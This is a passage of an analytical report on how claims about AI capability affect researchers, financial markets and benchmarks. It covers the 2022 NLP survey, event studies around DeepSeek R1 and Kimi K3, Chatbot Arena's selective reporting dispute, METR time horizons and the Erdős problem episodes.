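But guessing near 50% can't explain respondents' predictions about alternatives to scaling. About half of respondents thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, and about half said the same of assumptions built in by experts. Respondents underestimated both shares by 12 to 19 points, so their predictions were well below 50%. They thought the field was more committed to scaling than the survey found.

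The gap could instead come from an unrepresentative sample. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of ACL's members, and 37% of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter. If the researchers who didn't answer were keener on scaling, respondents may have judged the whole field's views more accurately than the figures suggest. But the sample would have to be very unrepresentative to account for the full 30 points.

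Respondents accurately predicted their colleagues' views on some famous disputes. They predicted that 49% would agree that a model trained only on text could in some sense understand language, and 51% did. Predictions about artificial general intelligence were also close. Michael and colleagues suggest that the popular discussion of scaling in 2022, when companies were announcing ever larger models, did not reflect what most NLP researchers thought. They did not ask respondents where their impressions came from, so the influence of company claims is only a reasonable guess.

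### How a misjudgement could make a claim come true

A claim can redirect a field even if few researchers believe it, as long as they think their colleagues do. Michael and colleagues give the example of a young researcher who avoids a topic she considers important because she expects reviewers to dismiss it. If many people reason like this, papers on the topic become rare, which seems to confirm that nobody values it. Similarly, in Merton's example of a bank run, a depositor who knows the bank is sound should still withdraw her money if she expects everyone else to.

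The share of researchers working on scaling can depend heavily on how many of them follow the crowd. Suppose 17% of researchers work on scaling because they believe in it, and half of the others choose by popularity. If that half think 47% of the field favours scaling, and 47% of them therefore work on it, the total share working on scaling is about 37%. If people then take that share as a sign of what the field believes, it falls to 32% in the next round, then 30%, and settles at 29%. The effect of the original overestimate fades, but copying keeps the share well above 17%. If all the others choose by popularity, the share instead climbs from 56% to 63% to 70% and eventually approaches 100%.

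In this example, the misjudgement gives scaling a fast start, but whether it takes over depends on how much researchers copy each other. Real researchers also look at results, so if scaled-up models had stopped improving, many of the copiers would have abandoned scaling, as customers abandoned expert systems. Scaling's popularity could also make the alternatives look worse than they are, since a method's potential is hard to see when few people develop it.

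### Later surveys

Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, partly updated the 2022 survey. Between November 2024 and January 2025 they asked 303 researchers, most of them academics, what they mean by "intelligence". More than 80% chose each of three criteria: generalisation, adaptability and reasoning. Yet only about 45% thought that most of their colleagues shared their notion of intelligence, while 35% were unsure and 20% thought they were in a minority. Researchers again seem to underestimate how much they agree. This test is looser than the 2022 one, because respondents didn't predict a percentage, and two people can choose the same criteria and still disagree about what counts as intelligent.

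Experts sometimes predict their peers' views fairly accurately. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked several groups of experts what share of the public would believe in digital minds ten years after the first one existed, and what the typical answer in their own group would be. The specialists in AI research and policy predicted 53.9% on average, and their group's median answer was 57.5%. The other groups were off by between 4 and 9 points. This question had no vocal public advocates comparable to those of scaling, which may be why the experts did not start with a distorted picture of their peers' views.

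The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents to the AAAI survey thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The survey's question differed from the one asked in 2022, and AI systems have improved a great deal since both surveys, so neither shows what researchers believe now.

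Højer and colleagues also asked researchers about their goals, allowing more than one answer. Of the respondents, 72.5% aimed to add to scientific knowledge, 58.1% to make useful technology, and 16.2% to create intelligent technology. Those with the last goal were more likely than the rest to call current language models intelligent. That belief may have drawn them to the goal, or working towards the goal may have made them more inclined to see the models as intelligent.

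## Market reactions to model announcements

Share prices give a different kind of evidence from surveys of researchers about who believes a capability claim, because investors, unlike survey respondents, lose money if they misjudge an AI company. Prices also respond within days. Economists measure these responses with event studies, which compare price changes around an event with the changes expected without it.

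### How an event study works

Suppose an AI lab announces a cheap new model, and an economist wants to know how the news affected a chip company's shares. She chooses a window of two days, the day of the announcement and the day after. From about a year of earlier prices, she works out that the shares normally gain 0.1% a day, plus 1.5% for every 1% rise in the market.

On the day of the announcement the market falls 1%, so the shares would normally fall 1.4%. They fall 5%, an "abnormal return" of −3.6%. The next day the market rises 0.4%, so the shares would normally rise 0.7%. They rise 1.7%, an abnormal return of +1%. The cumulative abnormal return over the two days is −2.6%.

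She then compares the two-day abnormal return of −2.6% with the shares' usual variation. If abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2% over one day, the standard deviation over two days is about 2.8%, so −2.6% could easily be chance. With 25 similar announcements at different times, the standard deviation of the average would be a fifth as large, about 0.57%, and an average of −2.6% would be very hard to attribute to chance.

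An event study measures only the market's reaction to what investors didn't expect, so if they already expected the model, the share price may hardly move on the day, however important the model is. The study also picks up the effect of any other news in the window. And it can't separate the effect of a company's claims about a model from the effect of the model itself, because both usually arrive together.

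### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek's claim about cost moved markets after it released R1 on 20 January 2025. The company had said that training the base model cost $5.576 million, while outside estimates were $79 million for GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. DeepSeek also charged $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, its comparable reasoning model. Investors inferred that AI companies would need fewer chips than analysts had assumed. Nvidia's shares closed 17.0% lower on Monday 27 January than on Friday 24 January.

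The inference about chips was wrong, at least over the next year and a half. Taboga reports that Nvidia had revenue of $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, up from $44 billion a year earlier. Weekly use of AI models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. He sees this growth as an example of the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource once they can use it more efficiently.

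Nvidia might have sold just as many chips if DeepSeek had never published a cost, because AI companies were already buying more every year, and reasoning models and agents use many more tokens per task. The prediction of weak chip demand was therefore not clearly self-defeating, even if cheap models encouraged more use.

In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. It ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests of ability. Unlike DeepSeek's model, K3 was not especially cheap. Running the index's tests cost 29% less with K3 than with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but 3.4 times as much as with GLM-5.2, a slightly weaker model from the Chinese lab Zhipu AI.

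The table shows Taboga's figures for the two episodes.

| | DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| PHLX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI lab) | no listed shares | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no listed shares | −35.1% |

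The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. In July 2026 the heaviest losses were at Chinese labs that sold models much like K3. Until then Zhipu had offered the highest-scoring open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also make open-weight models, but their shares barely fell or even rose. Taboga attributes this to their other businesses and large customer bases, which let them profit from AI whoever has the best model.

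This pattern suggests that investors responded to what each release implied, rather than selling technology shares whenever a Chinese lab did well. But the evidence is thin, since there are only two cases and chip shares fell in both. Two of the worst-hit companies in 2026 were not yet listed in 2025, so their shares could not have fallen then.

Taboga's figures are also simpler than a full event study because they are raw price changes, without the adjustment for normal movements used in the example above. He took the windows from market commentary about when prices moved, so each window probably contains a large fall. The DeepSeek window covers one trading day's change and the Kimi window covers two.

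Other news also affected share prices in both windows. Companies were reporting their earnings each time, and in July 2026 investors were already revaluing chip companies while the war between the United States and Iran escalated again. Taboga warns that the falls are not upper limits on the effect of the releases, since good news on the same days could have hidden part of it. Subtracting the market's fall would not fully solve this. Nvidia is so large that its own fall drags down the index, so the subtraction would also remove some of the effect being measured.

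### Shares around 65 releases

Averaging over many releases should cancel out much of the unrelated news. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied 65 releases from March 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 29 came from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which they call frontier providers, and 36 came from other companies.

For each model release, researchers ranked American companies by "AI exposure", a measure of how closely a company's share price had followed growth in AI use on OpenRouter over the previous 13 weeks. They then compared the most exposed fifth with the least exposed fifth. In the longest window they studied, from the release day to five trading days later, the most exposed companies gained 1.7 percentage points more around frontier releases.

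Borri and colleagues estimated normal returns from prices between 250 and 30 trading days before each release. They adjusted for market-wide movements, and then for other known patterns in share returns, such as differences between large and small companies. The last row also adjusts for momentum, the tendency of shares that have risen recently to keep rising. The figures in brackets are t-statistics, each estimate divided by its standard error. By convention, a t-statistic of about 2 or more is considered unlikely to be due to chance.

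| Adjustment | 29 frontier releases | 36 other releases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 points (3.31) | 1.0 points (2.60) |
| Whole market | 1.2 points (2.12) | 0.7 points (1.75) |
| Five factors | 0.7 points (1.39) | 0.2 points (0.71) |
| Five factors and momentum | 0.9 points (1.80) | 0.3 points (0.72) |

The effect of frontier releases roughly halves after the fuller adjustments and is then weakly significant at best. Borri and colleagues emphasise that the response to other releases is smaller. But the unadjusted gains differ by only about 0.75 points, with a standard error of about 0.65 if the two groups are independent, so it is not clear that investors respond more to the leading labs.

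The measured reaction also depends on the length of the event window. Borri and colleagues date DeepSeek R1 to its release on 20 January 2025, a public holiday on which American markets were closed, so their event day is 21 January. Their two-day window ends on 22 January and misses the 27 January sell-off, while their longest window includes it. A short window excludes unrelated news, but also trades by investors who take a week to decide what a claim means.

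The gap between the two groups of companies began to open several days before frontier releases were announced. Investors may have heard leaks or guessed what was coming. Labs may also tend to release models when news about AI is already good, in which case a rise attributed to the release would have started for other reasons.

A company can have a high "AI exposure" without making AI. Among the large companies in the S&P 500, AppLovin, whose software helps app developers advertise, has the highest score, and the chip designer AMD has one of the lowest. Retail is the most exposed industry, and the average for technology companies is close to zero. The study therefore can't show whether a new model raises the value of AI companies, but it suggests that investors revise their view of which companies will gain or lose from AI.

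Over the whole period, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by 0.60 percentage points a week. The gap was still 0.34 points after Borri and colleagues removed every week with a frontier release, so some of the 1.7-point gain around releases would probably have happened in an ordinary week.

### Bond yields after open and closed releases

Interest rates may reflect how investors expect AI to affect the whole economy. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to have killed everyone by then. If people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest. News that makes either outcome seem more likely should therefore raise long-term interest rates.

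The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in 2025 that yields on long-term US government bonds (the return a buyer would earn at the current price) fell rather than rose around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. The falls totaled about 1.5 percentage points, a large drop relative to an average yield of around 4.25%. One reading is that each new model made investors think extreme outcomes less likely, even though forecasters were predicting earlier dates for artificial general intelligence over the same period.

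Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, noted that nearly all of those models were closed, meaning their makers kept the weights secret. He studied 24 closed and 23 open-weight releases between late 2022 and 2025, and followed bond yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. When he pooled all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero.

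To test whether the gap was due to chance, he randomly reassigned the release dates to two groups 5,000 times, and found reasonably strong evidence of a real difference between open and closed releases. He also split the releases by how well the models performed, how far they were from the best model of the time, whether forecasters moved their dates for artificial general intelligence, and whether the open models came from China, but none of these consistently explained the pattern. The gap remained when he controlled for other economic news. It was smaller in windows of five days on either side of a release, where the rise after open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend.

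The 47 windows of 31 trading days fall within less than three years, so the average day is in about two of them. Björkegren's method assumes that the effects of overlapping releases add together. His random reassignment also can't rule out that open releases happened to come when yields were rising for other reasons.

Similar models pushed yields in opposite directions, which would be odd if investors were reacting to how capable AI had become. They may instead have been reacting to who would own the technology and who would borrow to use it. Open models let many more companies build their own systems, which could increase demand for loans. Björkegren offers this as one of several possible explanations, and he can't tell from his data which is right.

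### From share prices to computing power

A claim about AI capability could speed up AI progress through financial markets if it led investors to bid up companies' shares, the companies used the higher price to raise more money and spent it on computing power, and the extra computing power improved their models. Economists have measured how prices move around model releases, and company accounts and bond market surveys show how much companies borrow and spend. Researchers still have to infer how much of the borrowing depends on share prices and how much faster models improve as a result.

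A higher share price probably makes only a modest difference to how easily the largest companies can raise money. A company worth $1 trillion must sell about 2% of itself to raise $20 billion from new shares, or about 2.7% if its shares lose a quarter of their value. Big technology companies can also spend their profits or borrow. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2025), the Bank of England expected companies to raise about half of the money for AI infrastructure over five years from outside investors and lenders, mostly as debt.

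Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expected the largest cloud-computing companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's amount and about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that the Bank put these companies' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, including debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees.

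The Bank of England warned in its *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) that this financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Suppose a chip company invests $10 billion in an AI lab, and the lab spends it on the company's chips. The chip company reports $10 billion of sales, investors pay more for its shares because sales are growing, and the higher share price makes the next deal easier. This can continue for a while even if few customers want the lab's models. It is the clearest way in which belief in AI could be self-fulfilling, as depositors' fears were when they brought down Merton's bank.

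The Bank's main concern is a loss of confidence. When companies are each other's investors, customers and lenders, trouble at one spreads to the others. Falling share prices would then cut the money available for chips, reversing the loop. The Bank also notes that AI investment may be pushing up interest rates around the world, which would make new data centres more expensive to finance.

None of this shows how much companies borrow because their shares have risen. Expecting large profits from AI could both raise a company's share price and make it want to borrow. The DeepSeek episode doesn't help separate the two effects, because the company that lost the most value sold chips, while the companies that bought them could raise money about as easily as before, and Meta's shares rose.

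The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 is a better test because it also hit the buyers. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a broad, technology-heavy index, fell 5.5% and was about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) reported that the PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters's *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the November sell-off to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the building of data centres.

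The Bank of England found that the most advanced AI systems continued to improve over the same months. One would expect this even if share prices strongly influence AI development, because companies order chips and plan data centres long in advance. If the fall in share prices affects capability, the effect should appear first in new bond issues and chip orders, and later in the models. Even a drop in bond issues and orders would not show that share prices caused it, because the worries about returns that drove shares down could also have led managers to cut spending directly. The election's effect would be easier to interpret if it had hurt the shares of some AI companies more than others without changing where any of them could build.

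Investors' reactions probably have a stronger effect on young companies without large profits. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them. According to reports Taboga cites, it was planning at the time to list its shares in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion. Money from a listing would let it buy more computing power. However, its customers were responding to a model they could use, so the company's claims alone do not explain the demand.

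Even when money buys computing power, it may not improve models in proportion. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 2026) that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for training and running models, had accounted for most of the recent gains in capability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and outsiders had usually overestimated how much computing power went into them. Kaplan knows these figures first-hand, but his company benefits if investors think good research matters more than the largest budget.

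If he is right, a claim that attracts billions of dollars will speed up progress less than the sum suggests. Suppose a claim raises a lab's valuation by 10%, which leads the lab to buy 4% more computing power, and progress speeds up by a quarter of that percentage. The lab would then improve its models 1% faster. Nobody has measured how much a higher valuation increases computing power or how much that speeds up progress, so I invented both figures to show how quickly an effect can shrink from one step to the next.

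But computing power also helps researchers find better methods, because they have to test many ideas to discover the few that work. Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million covered one training run and left out, among other costs, the trials that taught the company how to do it so cheaply.

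## How capability claims and benchmarks shape each other

Benchmarks influence how a lab spends its money because they supply the numbers for its claims. Customers can't easily check a claim that one model "reasons better" than others, so a lab that wants to make it quotes a score on a test also run on its rivals' models. To beat that score, the rivals can train on material that resembles the test, or build several versions of a model and release whichever scores highest. If a computer can mark the answers, they can also give a model thousands of similar problems and reinforce whatever methods work.

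Journalists and investors treat rising benchmark scores as progress in AI. Work that raises these scores is easier to publish, so more researchers do it. People in the field may come to use "reasoning" to mean whatever the reasoning tests contain. Once the best systems get nearly every question right, someone writes a harder test and the labs start quoting that one.

Skills learned for some tests carry over to other work better than skills learned for others. Training a model on thousands of programming puzzles makes it better at the puzzles and probably at programming, while training it in the chatty style that voters on a website prefer may not make it better at anything besides winning their votes.

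### How shared tests came to organise AI research

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces modern benchmarking to DARPA, the military agency that also funded part of the 1980s AI boom. DARPA had the money and authority to establish the Common Task Framework, under which research groups worked on the same problem with the same data and scoring rule. This helped move the field from hand-written rules to machine learning. Such benchmarks split their examples into training and test sets and rank the results on a public leaderboard.

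In the late 1980s, the graduate student David Aha put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download, as Hardt and Recht (2021) recount in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*. Researchers could then rank methods by how well they did on unseen data. The ImageNet contest, which ran from 2010 to 2017, ranked methods the same way and became a showcase for deep learning.

Koch and Peterson argued in 2024 that this arrangement has narrowed the field. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI testing, summarises their case. Several families of methods, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, declined quickly after deep learning took off around 2014. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to the tests, which suit deep learning because its scores rise reliably with more data and computing power. If only a record score earns a prestigious publication,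 they write, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones".

Bekkerman and colleagues found that computer science papers have grown more alike since 2015, which fits this account. But researchers may also have dropped the older methods because deep learning worked better. The older methods never got the same money and attention, so it is hard to say how well they would have done with them.

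### The evaluation trap

*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) argues that a field can lose sight of the ability it set out to measure. This goes further than Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. When a school teaches only to the exam, marks rise without pupils learning more, but an inspector can discover this by testing them in another way. Kalaitzidis thinks that in AI the goal itself can change. If researchers come to define learning as improvement on a fixed set of questions, nobody looks for the kinds of learning those questions leave out or writes a test that would show they are missing.

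The trap starts when developers assume that a good test score is evidence of the broader ability, an assumption Kalaitzidis calls transferability. They optimise for the test and get systems that look capable under test conditions. When such a system fails elsewhere, they add data or train for longer, which won't help if the system lacks something the ability requires.

Kalaitzidis illustrates this with a 2026 proposal by Dupoux and colleagues, who complain that current models learn essentially nothing after release and propose AI that keeps learning from the world. He thinks a system that only imitated this kind of learning could pass their proposed tests, because the tests have fixed solutions and ordinary performance measures. He recommends an audit before anyone builds a test, in which the designers state the ability, identify the theory behind it, work out what a system would need to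 have it, and check whether a system without those things could still pass.

The audit would catch careless tests, but it relies on a debatable idea of ability. Someone who buys software cares whether it works in new situations, not which mechanism makes it work. If having an ability just means reliably succeeding, the mechanism doesn't matter. Kalaitzidis partly allows for this by saying that people should reject his framework if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in truly new conditions as well as his criteria do. He doesn't run that comparison, so the trap remains a plausible argument rather than a finding.

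### Choosing the best score on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute about selective reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for each opponent's strength. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

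*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million head-to-head comparisons on Chatbot Arena, involving 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only their chosen version's score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released its Llama 4 models. Google tested ten over three months, and academic labs tested none.

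If a company tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score, that score will be too high on average, even when all the versions are equally good, because the best score is usually also a lucky one. For example, if 27 identical versions each get a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

To check this on the live site, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is about what chance would produce. The 38-point gap between the different versions is harder to attribute to chance, though the margins of error overlap.

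Several authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any provider could test as many versions as the site had room for. By its count, it had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI.

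LMArena also objected to a simulation in the paper. Singh and colleagues report that it produced a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one part of the paper and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena points out that the gain depends entirely on how much variation the simulation assumes. LMArena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes come in. This is consistent with the 20 points in the example above, since more votes mean less noise. LMArena is probably right that luck alone adds little to a score based on thousands of votes.

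A company that tests 27 genuinely different versions also learns which one Arena voters like best. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best models, but it is a benefit only if voters' preferences reflect what users need. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to please human judges, and that differed from the version it released to the public. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the public version to the leaderboard. Willison later wrote that LMArena's reply to the paper skipped the paper's most interesting point, that companies could discard low scores without anyone seeing them.

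Singh and colleagues also showed how training towards the leaderboard could work. Google's and OpenAI's models had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of test questions drawn from the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its results on other tasks hardly improved. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. That limits what the experiment shows about the leaderboard itself, although Singh and colleagues report that scores on the two correlate almost perfectly. The experiment is still good evidence that a model can score higher on a test of this kind without improving much elsewhere.

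LMArena promised to state openly that every provider may test several versions. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena would mark its score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. It did not accept the paper's main recommendation, to publish every score.

### A test made of paid work

Claims that AI agents would soon do people's jobs gave researchers a reason to test them on real work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and measured how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects, which challenged claims that AI could already replace remote workers.

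In November 2026, Anthropic used the index to make a capability claim, thirteen months after the index appeared as a check on companies' claims. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Developers may have trained their agents on similar projects, since a published test shows them what kind of work to practise. If so, the test directed them to useful work, because clients had paid for projects of this kind. Sceptics who cited the 2.5% result in 2025 should also accept the 41.3% result, though that still leaves more than half of the projects below a professional standard.

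### How METR's time horizon became a headline

METR, a non-profit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI models, wanted to express test results in units people understand. It pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI model try the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the time humans need increases. The "50% time horizon" is the human completion time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. A model that succeeds at nearly all ten-minute tasks, half of the four-hour tasks and almost none of the forty-hour tasks has a horizon of four hours.

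| Date | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | best public model | about 1 hour |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | best public models, on new and harder tasks | up to 27 hours |

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, had already found the same pace, up from about threefold a year before 2024.

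METR's chart spread far beyond the people who test AI models. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople posting it repeatedly, and quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it many people's first introduction to the case that AI will matter a great deal. The group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that Vice-President Vance read, called the chart the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The journalist Thompson (2026) writes in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* that a metric that becomes a meme "gains in popularity what it loses in precision".

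METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks. People often take it to mean how long an AI can work by itself, but agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. A model with a two-hour horizon also can't do everything that a person does in two hours. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic marking. The model is compared with someone like a new hire who doesn't know the project. In January 2026 METR published a post by its researcher Thomas Kwa to correct such misreadings.

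Meanwhile, measurement became harder. METR noted in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less. When a model succeeds at nearly all the tasks, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it added longer tasks.

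One noisy figure can easily change people's minds, as Cotra's own forecast shows. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. After the Opus 4.6 estimate, she thought this was much too low. The 27-hour figure METR published in November is close to her original guess, although the two aren't strictly comparable because the tasks changed.

Outside checks support the trend more than the individual numbers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute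 and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains on the chart.

Much research depends on judgement that no program can mark, and METR's update also tested some work of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 still reached "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. This is some evidence against the kind of fixed ceiling Kalaitzidis describes, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

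AI can perform much worse in ordinary work than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark results with data OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. From a general index of test scores, he calculated that the best models of September 2026 should have succeeded 80% of the time at tasks of 26.7 hours. In the companies' data, the task length at that success rate was roughly 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google.

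His method overstates the gap somewhat. The 26.7 hours is a reconstruction, not a METR measurement, and an 80% success rate may be out of reach when employees hand over tasks that are badly specified or impossible. At the 50% level the gap looks closer to tenfold, judging by the 46% success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks of two to four hours. Even so, someone who saw only the chart would expect much more from an AI colleague than OpenAI's staff were getting.

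### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions and offered cash for answers to some of them. In 2023 another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, started a website to track which ones people had solved. He marked a problem "open" if he didn't know of a solution, so, as The Decoder explains, a solution to an "open" problem may already exist.

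In October 2025 OpenAI staff reported that GPT-5 had done well on the list. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the first post was modest. The mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, went on to write that it had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems that had all been open for decades. This was false, because the problems had only been listed as open.

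Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found published solutions that he hadn't known about. Weil deleted it. Within days, Olson (2025) cited the episode in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence looked less and less clear. That conclusion was also too strong, because finding ten forgotten proofs that Bloom, who keeps the list, had missed is useful work, and the episode was no evidence of what the next model could do.

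Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how two friends in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, began giving batches of the problems to GPT-5.2 in December. The model made little headway when they told it that the problems were unsolved, so they presented them as easier than they were. On Christmas morning Barreto made the same mistake as Weil when he announced a solution to problem 333. Hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper.

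On 4 January 2026 the pair had a proof of problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. Barreto checked its logic with Aristotle, an AI tool for verifying proofs. That month a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 problems listed as open. It had solved four and found existing solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team's agent solved 9 of 353 problems for a few hundred dollars each. The team tried only problems already written in formal logic.

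On 20 May OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture on unit distances, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results from its Astra model, including solutions to three more of Erdős's problems.

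The false claim could not have helped make itself literally true, because it was about GPT-5 and the proofs came from later models. But the broader idea that AI could solve Erdős problems came true about eleven weeks after Weil's post.

The post may have helped by showing people interested in AI that there was a public list of hard problems and that the first real AI solution was still to come. Barreto's Christmas announcement claimed the first case of an AI solving an Erdős problem "not previously resolved by humans", apparently with the October embarrassment in mind. But Bloom had corrected the post's claim almost at once, so few people can have acted because they believed it.

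Quanta Magazine doesn't mention the October claim, and the causes it gives seem sufficient without it. Bloom had added a comment section in August 2025, two months before Weil's post, and a community was already forming around it. Most Erdős problems belong to areas of mathematics that suit language models, and they range from minor to very hard, so even a moderately able model could solve a few. The mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman says that labs realised the collection could serve as a benchmark. Seven of Astra's ten results were not on Erdős problems, so the models had improved at mathematics in general. The claim was mostly premature, though it may have brought the first solutions forward by a few weeks. Visitor numbers for Bloom's site before and after the post might show whether it did.

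It probably had more effect on how OpenAI announced its next result. *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) notes that in May the company published supporting remarks from mathematicians, including Bloom, alongside the proof.

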